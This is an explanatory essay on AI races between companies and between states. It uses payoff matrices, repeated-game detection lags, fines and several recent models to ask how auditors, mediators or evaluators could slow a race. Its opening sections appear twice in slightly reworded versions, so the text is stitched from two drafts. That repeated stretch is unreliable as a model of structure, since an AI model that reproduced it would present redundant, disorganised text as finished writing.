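# Can New Actors Break the Race Between AI Developers and Between States?

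## How a race works as a game, and what an outsider can change

In an AI race, each side develops artificial intelligence faster than it would if it were sure the others would hold back. The sides may be companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or states, chiefly the United States and China. They have reason to hurry because the first to build a far more capable system may gain markets, influence over technical standards and perhaps a military advantage. But they also have reason to be cautious, because hurrying leaves less time for testing, and a system that its makers cannot control could harm everyone, including the winner.

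Several leaders of AI companies say they want the race to slow down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for "pacing the frontier", which means holding the advance of AI capabilities to a rate that safety work can match, without stopping it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. The long-standing obstacle is that a firm that slows down alone may lose the race.

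One proposed way out of the race is to involve third parties, who are not racing themselves but can observe, advise, reward, punish or insure those who are. Auditors, mediators, insurers, judges and private citizens could all fill this role. Whether a third party changes what the racers do depends a good deal on which game the racers are playing.

### Three games that look alike

In this game, two AI labs must each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hold back or race. The first number in each cell is Lab 1's payoff and the second is Lab 2's.

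| | Lab 2 holds back | Lab 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab 1 holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Lab 1 races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Lab 2 holds back, Lab 1 gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If Lab 2 races, Lab 1 gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Lab 1 therefore does better by racing whatever Lab 2 does. Lab 2 faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This game is called the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in 1950.

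A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. Both labs racing is an equilibrium, since a lab that held back alone would see its payoff fall from 1 to 0. If both hold back, however, either lab could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by racing, so mutual restraint is not an equilibrium. Two labs can therefore sincerely agree that mutual restraint would be better and still have no reason to keep the agreement.

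Small changes to the numbers produce different games.

| Game | Both hold back | Lone racer | Left behind | Both race | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Both race |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Both hold back, or both race |
| Chicken | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | One races, the other holds back |

The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Here the lone racer gets 2 instead of 5, perhaps because it would probably lose control of what it built. Restraint is now the best response to restraint, but racing is still the best response to racing, so a lab's choice depends on whether it trusts its rival to hold back. With these payoffs, a lab should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is greater than one half. Other payoffs can require more trust. In the encyclopedia's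 example, the stag is worth 4 to each hunter and the hare 3, so a hunter needs to be 75% sure that his partner will hunt the stag too.

In a game of chicken, both labs do worst if they both race. Each lab wants to race only if the other gives way, so each has an incentive to look as if it cannot stop.

### Which game is the AI race?

People often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, and Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out when that description is right in a RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic and military relevance. One country is certain to reach AGI, and the first to do so receives a payoff of A while the other receives B. A country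 that stays on the baseline while its rival accelerates arrives first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

Accelerating against a cautious rival thus brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) and a shared risk worth c. When the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is larger, it is a coordination game like the stag hunt. The RAND report's title covers only half of this result. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain is 2, so a shared risk worth 1 leaves both countries in a prisoner's dilemma and a shared risk worth 3 puts them in a coordination game.

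*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the opposite case with a similar tool. If nobody builds superintelligence, everyone gets 0. A lone builder gains W if the system shares its maker's aims and loses D if it does not. If q is the chance of failure, building alone beats a mutual pause only when (1 − q)W is greater than qD, or equivalently when q is below W/(W + D). A 10% chance of failure is therefore enough to turn the race into a stag hunt if failure is nine times as bad as success is good, and a 1% chance is enough if it is 99 times as bad.

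The two models are more alike than their titles suggest. Each contains both games, and in each the best response to a rival who races is to race. They differ in what holding back means. In the RAND model, someone reaches AGI even if both sides hold back, so there is always a prize for being first. In the essay, a mutual pause means that nobody builds, and the harm of coming second does not affect the threshold. Pacing, under which capabilities keep advancing, looks more like the RAND version. To get the rivals out of the dilemma, the danger must then be large relative to the advantage that a burst of speed would give.

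Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the race between states is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They say a race to superintelligence makes strategic sense only if the winner gains a decisive military advantage. But racing for such an advantage would also tempt the losing state to attack first, leave less time to learn to control the system, and give enormous power to a few people inside the winning country. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that, unlike with nuclear arms, many of the worst risks of advanced AI may fall first on its own developers and users.

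*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) estimates the points at which the race changes from one game to another. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and expresses the cost of losing control as a multiple of the value of a safe win. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is feasible, its formulas give two thresholds. Both states race if the cost is below about 0.76, they are in a stag hunt if it is between that and about 2.2, and each would stop whatever the other did if it is higher. When one state is well ahead, there is also a case in which the leader prefers to pause and the laggard prefers to race. The thresholds apply to the cost each state perceives, so two governments could face the same danger and play different games.

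Chicken gets less attention. Abraham and colleagues define it in an appendix and set it aside as unrealistic, but that judgment relies on their assumption that one reckless racer is as dangerous as two. They list this assumption among those that later work might relax, and relaxing it can turn the game into chicken. For example, if the numbers above stay the same but a lone racer creates a shared risk worth 1 and two racers create one worth 4, each country gets 2 when both race, while a country left behind by a lone racer gets 3.

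Rivals may even prefer racing together to holding back together, a case game theorists call Deadlock. The payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) have this form within any single round, with each player getting 2 if both cut corners and 1 if both play safe. The dilemma appears only over the whole race, as risk accumulates. Two safe players finish with 59 each on average, and two unsafe players with 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so the safe pair does better once the risk of disaster passes about 13%. A player who looks one quarter ahead may therefore be playing a different game from one who looks ten years ahead.

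I don't expect one side to win this dispute, and for an outsider, understanding how a particular race works matters more than what it is called. *To regulate or not*, a 2019 modelling paper, warned that "blindly imposing regulations may not have the anticipated effect", because private and common interests conflict only under specific conditions.

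## How a race works as a game, and what an outsider can change

In an AI race, each side advances artificial intelligence faster than it would if it were sure the others would hold back. The sides may be companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or states, chiefly the United States and China. Each has reasons to hurry, because the first to build a far more capable system may gain markets, influence over technical standards and perhaps a military advantage. But they all have reasons to be cautious too, because haste leaves less time for testing, and a system that its makers cannot control could harm everyone, including the winner.

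Several leaders of AI companies say they would like the race to go slower. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for "pacing the frontier", which means holding the advance of AI capabilities to a rate that safety work can match, without stopping it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. The companies face the familiar problem that a firm that slows down alone may lose the race.

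One proposed way out of the race is to involve third parties, which are not racing themselves but can observe, advise, reward, punish or insure those who are. Auditors, mediators, insurers, judges and private citizens could all fill this role. Whether they change what the racers do depends a good deal on which game the racers are playing.

### Three games that look alike

In this game, two AI labs each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hold back or race. The first number in each cell is Lab 1's payoff and the second is Lab 2's.

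| | Lab 2 holds back | Lab 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab 1 holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Lab 1 races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Lab 2 holds back, Lab 1 gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If Lab 2 races, Lab 1 gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Lab 1 does better by racing in both cases. Lab 2 faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. This game is called the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation tested a game of this kind in 1950 by having two colleagues play it a hundred times.

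A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. It is an equilibrium for both labs to race, because a lab that held back alone would see its payoff fall from 1 to 0. If both held back, either could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by racing, so mutual restraint is not an equilibrium. Two labs can therefore sincerely agree that mutual restraint would be better and still have no selfish reason to keep the agreement.

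Small changes to the numbers produce different games.

| Game | Both hold back | Lone racer | Left behind | Both race | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Both race |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Both hold back, or both race |
| Chicken | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | One races, the other holds back |

The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. In the stag hunt version of the race, a lab that races alone gets 2 instead of 5, perhaps because it would probably lose control of what it built. A lab now does best to hold back if its rival holds back, but still does best to race if its rival races, so its choice depends on whether it trusts the rival. With these payoffs, a lab should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is better than one half. The threshold can be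 higher with other payoffs. In the encyclopedia's own example, the stag is worth 4 to each hunter and the hare 3, so a hunter needs to be 75% sure that his partner will hunt the stag.

In a game of chicken, both labs do worst if they both race. Each lab wants to race if the other will give way, and to give way if the other will not, so each has an incentive to appear unable to stop.

### Which game is the AI race?

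The race is often described as a prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), shows when that description is right. In its model, two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic and military relevance. One of them is certain to reach AGI. The first to do so receives A and the other receives B. A country that stays on the baseline while its rival accelerates gets there first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

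Accelerating against a cautious rival thus brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) and a shared risk worth c. When the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is larger, it is a coordination game with the structure of a stag hunt. The RAND report finds both cases, though its title covers only one. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. The gain is then 2, so the countries face a prisoner's dilemma if the shared risk is worth 1 and a coordination game if it is worth 3.

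*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues the opposite with a similar tool. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes and everyone gets 0. A lone builder gains W if it aligns the system with its own aims and loses D if it fails, which happens with probability q. Building alone beats a mutual pause only if (1 − q)W > qD, or equivalently q < W/(W + D). A 10% chance of failure is therefore enough to turn the race into a stag hunt if D is nine times W, and a 1% chance is enough if D is 99 times W.

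The two models are more alike than their titles suggest. Each contains both games, and in each the best reply to a racer is to race. They differ in what happens when both rivals hold back. In the RAND model someone still reaches AGI, so there is still a prize for being first. In the essay nobody builds it, so the loss from coming second does not affect the threshold. Pacing looks more like the RAND version, because capabilities keep advancing. In that case, danger gets the rivals out of the dilemma only when it is large compared with the advantage they would gain from a burst of speed.

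Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the race between states is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their view, racing to superintelligence makes strategic sense only if the winner gains a decisive military advantage. But they argue that such a large advantage would also tempt the loser to attack first, shorten the time for learning to control the system, and give enormous power to a few people inside the winning country. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that, unlike with nuclear arms, many of the worst risks of advanced AI may fall first on its own developers and users.

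*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how the game between two states changes with the cost of losing control, measured relative to the value of a safe win. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is feasible, both race if the cost is below about 0.76. Between that and about 2.2, they are in a stag hunt. Above 2.2, each would stop whatever the other did. When one state is ahead, the leader may prefer to pause while the laggard sees a chance to overtake it. These results depend on the cost each government perceives, so two governments could face the same danger and act as if they were in different games.

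Chicken gets less attention. Abraham and colleagues define it in an appendix and set it aside as unrealistic, but that judgment relies on their assumption that one reckless racer is as dangerous as two. They list this assumption among those that later work might relax. If the other numbers above stay the same, but a lone racer creates a shared risk worth 1 and two racers create one worth 4, then each country gets 2 when both race, and a country left behind by a lone racer gets 3. The game is then chicken, because a country whose rival is racing does better by holding back than by racing too.

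In the game that theorists call Deadlock, the rivals would rather race together than hold back together. Any single round in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has this form, since each player gets 2 if both cut corners and 1 if both play safe. The dilemma appears only over the whole race, as risk accumulates. Two safe players finish with 59 each on average, and two unsafe ones with 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so both do better playing safe once the total risk of disaster exceeds about 13%. A lab that looks one quarter ahead may therefore be in a different game from one that looks ten years ahead.

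An outsider that misunderstands the game will choose the wrong remedy. *To regulate or not* (2019), an early modelling paper, warned that blanket regulation may not work as intended, because private and common interests conflict only under specific conditions.

### Four things an outsider can change

An outsider can still try to change what the rivals know about each other, what they gain or lose by each choice, what they expect each other to do, and which other issues are linked to the race.

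In a prisoner's dilemma played once, Lab 1 does better by racing even if it can watch Lab 2's data centres live, so knowing what its rival is doing doesn't change its choice. In a stag hunt, that knowledge may be all the labs need to cooperate. Katzke and Futerman distinguish commitment devices, which change the payoffs, from verification, which leaves the payoffs alone and raises each side's confidence in the other. They add that verification need not be perfect, because the more the rivals prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, the less certain each has to be of the other's restraint. They also draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring that reveals enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to endanger the state being monitored. This is one reason to use a third party for monitoring. If both sides trust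 it, it can see the secrets and report only whether each side is complying.

Courts, regulators, insurers and funders can change what the racers gain or lose. But Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, objects that earlier remedies, such as liability rules and profit-sharing clauses, need an outside agent with the power to coerce, and that no such agent has authority over states. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could shift the payoffs when survival is at stake. Penalties therefore look more promising against firms, which are subject to a government.

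A mediator with no evidence and no money can still change what each lab expects the other to do. If it names a date for both labs to slow down, each has a reason to think the other will. In a stag hunt, that can be enough for both to slow down, and in chicken, a mediator's recommendation can settle which lab gives way. In what game theorists call a correlated equilibrium, a mediator privately recommends an action to each player, and each does best by following its recommendation if the others follow theirs. No recommendation helps in a prisoner's dilemma played once, because each lab does better by racing whatever the other does.

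Issue linkage means tying conduct on one matter to rewards or penalties on another. For example, a country that races could lose access to a market, which has the same effect in the payoff matrix as a fine.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose an outsider fines any lab that races. Let f be the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A lab that races alone now gets 5 − f, and if two labs race, each gets 1 − f.

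If f is above 2, racing yields less than 3 against a cautious rival and less than 0 against a racing one. Holding back is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so the dilemma is gone. If f is below 1, racing is still the better choice in both cases, so the labs race as before and end up with lower payoffs.

A fine between 1 and 2 turns the dilemma into a game of chicken. At a fine of 1.5, a lab that races alone gets 3.5, which is still more than the 3 it gets if both hold back. But if both race, each loses 0.5, which is worse than the 0 a lab gets when it is left behind. Either one lab races and the other gives way, or both choose at random, in which case each races in equilibrium with probability 2 − f, or one half here. A regulator that sets too small a fine may therefore replace a predictable race with a standoff in which each lab hopes the other will give way.

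The less likely an auditor is to catch a violation, the larger the fine needed to make restraint safe. An auditor who catches half of all violations needs a fine above 4, and one who catches a tenth needs a fine above 20. If the penalty applies only to a lab that races while its rival holds back, even a very large fine leaves mutual racing stable. The game is then a stag hunt, in which each lab will hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same, and someone still has to build that trust.

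### How long cheating can go unseen

Real rivals choose repeatedly, so they can punish each other without an outside authority. In a strategy called a grim trigger, both labs hold back until one sees the other race, and then both race forever. The discount factor δ is the value today of one point in the next round. It reflects how patient the labs are and how likely another round is.

Now suppose cheating goes unseen for k rounds. This is the detection lag, the time between a side's breaking an agreement and its rival's learning of it. A lab that keeps the agreement earns 3 in every round. A cheat earns 5 for k rounds and 1 in every round after that, which is worth a steady 5 − 4δᵏ per round. Restraint holds when 3 is at least as much as that, or

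δᵏ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

The numerator is the gain from cheating, and the denominator is what the cheat loses when the other lab responds. At a discount factor of 0.9, restraint survives if cheating goes unseen for six rounds (0.53) but fails if it goes unseen for seven (0.48). If a round is a month, a monitor that shortens the detection lag from seven months to six therefore makes restraint sustainable without fining or paying anyone. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar limit on the lag in a richer model, at intermediate levels of risk.

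Fast detection makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because mutual racing from the start is still an equilibrium. The rival must also learn what was detected, since it can't respond to a finding that a regulator keeps to itself.

A small penalty has more effect in the repeated game than in the single game. If each round of racing also brings an expected penalty of 0.8, which is too small to matter on its own, the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.3, and restraint holds with a lag of eleven rounds at the same discount factor.

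The threat of retaliation works only if the rival can still respond once it discovers the cheating, and sceptics question whether it can. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 called a safety treaty "fanciful" because a side that broke out could reach a decisive lead too easily. If the cheat has already won by the time anyone notices, it can't be punished in later rounds. Abraham and colleagues include a milder version of this worry in their repeated game, where AGI may arrive in any round and end the contest. They find restraint easier to sustain when arrival in a given round is unlikely. The matrix gives a similar result. If a lab sees a one-in-five chance that the race will end in any given round, its discount factor is at most 0.8, and restraint survives only if cheating goes undetected for no more than three rounds, so monitors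 have to detect cheating faster as the end of the race gets closer.

### Outsiders and new competitors

A new actor can also enter as a racer, which makes restraint harder. Roussel and colleagues model two states but expect, from earlier work, that more players would leave less room for a pause. For example, in the stag hunt above, a lab should hold back if it is more than 50% sure that its rival will. Suppose that a single racer is enough to spoil restraint for everyone, and that each rival holds back with probability 0.9, independently of the others. A lab facing one rival can be 90% sure that rival will hold back, but a lab facing seven can be only 48% sure that all of them will, so it races. A newcomer that builds frontier models to set a good example still adds to the number of rivals.

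An actor that stays out of the race may also fail to slow it. Kapelko proposes a matchmaker that builds no AI itself but arranges deals in which labs share computing power and data. Because these deals would bring powerful systems sooner, the matchmaker would charge a fee matched to the extra danger and spend the money on safety research. Kapelko warns that if too much of this research also improves capabilities, each new deal speeds up the race by more than it adds to safety.

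## What race models and experiments say about seeing a rival's progress

If an auditor published how far each leading AI lab had got, the report could reassure labs playing a stag hunt that nobody was rushing. But it could also show a lab that a rival was close behind, and tempt it to skip some safety tests. Researchers have modelled the effects of such knowledge since 2013 and reached different answers.

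### A model in which ignorance is safest

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams gain speed by giving up precautions. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions.

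A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival builds a working AI gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ sets how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, the teams are about equally capable, so a little corner-cutting can decide the race.

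Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s and losing to a rival is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es and the expected gain is εes/µ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added a risk of ε for nothing. That costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

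s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. More enmity makes winning more valuable. More teams give each one a smaller chance of winning anyway, so each has less to lose by cutting corners.

If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the biggest risks, because a strong team is likely to win without them. If all the capabilities are public, only the gap between the top two teams matters. The leader sets its safety at that gap divided by the enmity between teams, e, or at 1 if the gap is larger than e. For example, with an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The runner-up would have to lower its own safety to 0.2 to overtake it, so winning would be worth 0.2. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.2, because an enmity of 0.5 halves the value of the leader's 0.4 chance of avoiding disaster, so the runner-up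 has no reason to try. The leader keeps its place by accepting a 60% chance of disaster, or 90% if its lead is only 0.05.

Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall risk of disaster. These examples come from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
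| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The first row shows the model's best-known result, that danger grows as the teams learn more. The second shows the effect of adding teams. The third is an exception to the first: when enmity and µ are both low, publishing every team's capability can be safer than leaving each team to guess about the others. Adding teams can also reduce the danger when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took large risks.

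Armstrong and colleagues cautiously concluded from this that teams should be encouraged to share what they know when enmity and µ are low and to keep it private otherwise, but they warned that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. They had more confidence in reducing enmity and persuading teams to merge. Complete ignorance is also hard to arrange. In 2013 they could argue that nobody really knew their own capability because nobody knew how hard AI was to build, but that is less convincing now that companies release competing models and test them against each other.

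### How much a small lead decides

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a draft of the journal article *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), adds luck to a race between two teams. A number m, called decisiveness, sets how much a lead counts. A team whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when it is 6 and 88% when it is 20. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the case in which m is infinite.

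Publishing capabilities now makes teams more careful if they find they are far apart, but leads them to cut corners if they find they are close together. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge, where each team knows only its own capability, only when m was above about 6. In a less decisive race, cutting corners gains a team little, so teams that know they are far apart quickly become more careful. Teams with only private knowledge keep taking risks because they never learn that one of them has no real chance of winning. Complete ignorance was still at least as safe as either public or private knowledge.

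Emery and colleagues expect a small lead in real AI development to count for more if progress comes from putting more computing power into known algorithms, and for less if researchers have to search among many possible approaches. They also relaxed the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the losers' systems are dangerous too, the risk rises, partly because each team leaves some of the safety work to the other.

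A public ranking of labs is therefore most dangerous when two labs are nearly tied and a small lead would decide the race. This strengthens the case for an auditor that reports only whether each lab is complying.

### Racing and pacing when rivals can respond

The teams in these two models choose a safety level once and can't react to what the others do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, and the capability frontier is the higher of the two. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g that is slower than racing.

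There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once it moves above, both firms face a disaster hazard, which is the chance per year of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The hazard can grow as the frontier gets further ahead of safety. Under the pacing strategy, the firms move along the threshold at speed g. If one firm is ahead, it waits for the other to catch up, and then they go on together.

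Each firm's profits grow at a rate α from its own progress at full speed and shrink at a rate β from its rival's. Suppose α is 20% a year, β is 10% a year, and a firm that paces itself advances at half of racing speed (g = 0.5). If both firms race instead of pacing, each gains an extra 10% a year from its own progress and loses an extra 5% to its rival's, for a net gain of 5%, or (1 − g)(α − β) in general. If its rival will race anyway, a firm gains the full 10%, or (1 − g)α, by racing too. These two quantities divide the possible races into three regions.

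| Hazard from racing | Equilibrium | What an outsider could usefully do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Only racing | Penalise racing, or speed up safety research |
| From 5% to 10% a year | Racing or pacing | Get both firms to expect pacing, and reveal hidden progress |
| Above 10% a year | Only pacing | Show the firms how large the hazard is |

The hazard here is an average that Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard. It is the constant rate that would make racing exactly as bad for a firm as the true, changing risk does.

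When the hazard is below 5%, the firms are in Deadlock, since both earn more by racing together than by pacing together. Reports on progress can't change that, but a large enough penalty or faster safety research could. If safety research advanced at 90% of racing speed, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 1% and 2%. At a constant hazard of 4%, the only equilibrium would then be pacing instead of racing. But faster safety research may not be enough if the hazard grows in proportion to the frontier's distance above the threshold, because mutual racing can then remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

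Between 5% and 10%, the race resembles a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh simulated a leader that slowed down alone until its rival caught up, then started racing again. It ended up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. An outsider without money or legal powers has the most to offer in this range.

When the danger is above 10%, the leader gains from slowing for a while, even if its rival never slows. The firms don't need anyone to watch them, but they do need to know that the danger is that high. If the frontier is already far above the threshold, the leader may keep racing because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so pacing may no longer be attractive by the time a late outsider arrives.

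### Progress that stays inside the lab

AI companies have more capable models internally than the ones they sell. To study this, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a rival sees a new model only when its maker deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm can then pretend to advance only as fast as safety does while it races in secret. If safety advances at half the speed of racing, two years of secret racing give the firm a lead equal to one year of full-speed work. The rival can start racing once it finds out, but the firm that cheated keeps its lead.

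The lag matters only in the middle region. Below it, pacing fails however quickly firms learn of a rival's progress, and above it, pacing can hold at any lag. Within it, pacing holds only up to a maximum lag. If the firms in the example discount future profits at 30% a year and the hazard is constant once the frontier passes the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum of about ten months at a hazard of 6% a year, 2.7 years at 7.5% and six years at 9%. These numbers are only illustrative, but the maximum is shortest, and fast monitoring therefore matters most, when the danger is just large enough to make pacing worthwhile.

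Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a firm could shorten the lag by admitting an embedded evaluator, such as METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with access close to an employee's. Here the firm can benefit from being watched, because a rival that can see what is happening inside the firm has less reason to race.

But faster news can also make each firm wait for the other. In an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) treats stopping as permanent. When the danger is high, each firm wants both to stop but would rather stop second, so that it never falls behind. If news travels very slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If it travels fast enough, they always stop eventually, though later than they would with instant news.

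The result also depends on trust, because a firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, the firms may either stop immediately or race until disaster. In that case, a modest improvement in monitoring can do harm, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. A larger improvement makes an early stop possible again, because a firm that stops first knows its rival will soon see this and follow. An evaluator that reports every six months could therefore be worse than one that reports once a year, even if weekly reports would be better than either.

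Seeing a rival's progress may have a different effect at the end of a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race for a decisive strategic advantage and finds that verification slows the development phase but makes the final "breakout" stage less stable.

### Why the models disagree about information

The models differ mainly in what rivals learn about each other and how they can use it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable the others are and then make one choice. A leader can use this information to work out how many precautions it must give up to stay ahead, but the information can't help anyone keep a promise. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn how their rival is behaving and can respond, which gives each firm a reason to keep its promise.

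The payoffs also differ. In the 2013 model, a tiny lead wins the whole prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a slightly better product brings slightly higher profits, so developers don't suddenly panic when they discover that the race is close. Emery and colleagues' work connects the two models, since publishing capabilities becomes less dangerous as small leads become less decisive.

An outsider sometimes can't report a lab's conduct without revealing its capability. If an evaluator announces that a lab has gone faster than the agreed pace, the lab's rivals learn that it has moved ahead.

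Labs could go further and share the research itself. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, they would slow to the same pace as under the rule, because no lab could get ahead and each would bear the full danger that its own discoveries created. Gan notes that real open-source releases fall short of this because they come late, leave out some research and reach foreign rivals.

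In the same model, audits that set no limit on speed do not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much by going faster. Audits can reduce the danger by making labs spend more on safety, but only up to a point. In Gan's main scenario, racing labs face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Requiring every lab to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety lowers that to 54%, and coordinating on speed lowers it to 4%. These figures depend on assumptions about danger that Gan calls illustrative, so the comparison between the policies is more informative than the exact percentages.

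### What people did in a laboratory race

Players in race models calculate their best move, but real people often don't. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both companies chose between Safe and Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately, whatever the rival did. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the race, so races lasted nine rounds on average. The company that had gone furthest won a prize of 100 units.

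Only a company that won or tied could suffer a setback, which would wipe out everything it had earned. The probability depended on how often the company had chosen Unsafe, and the maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A company that finished behind kept its smaller earnings no matter how often it had chosen Unsafe.

The data supported neither of the researchers' two main preregistered predictions. People facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as people facing 60%. Their appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, did not predict their behaviour.

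Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people copied their rivals. For a player who was level with their rival and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. The evidence on falling behind is weaker, although it gave the study its title. When both players had just played Safe, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead (p = 0.048). This result was no longer statistically significant when the analysis left out the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those who were ahead took slightly more risks.

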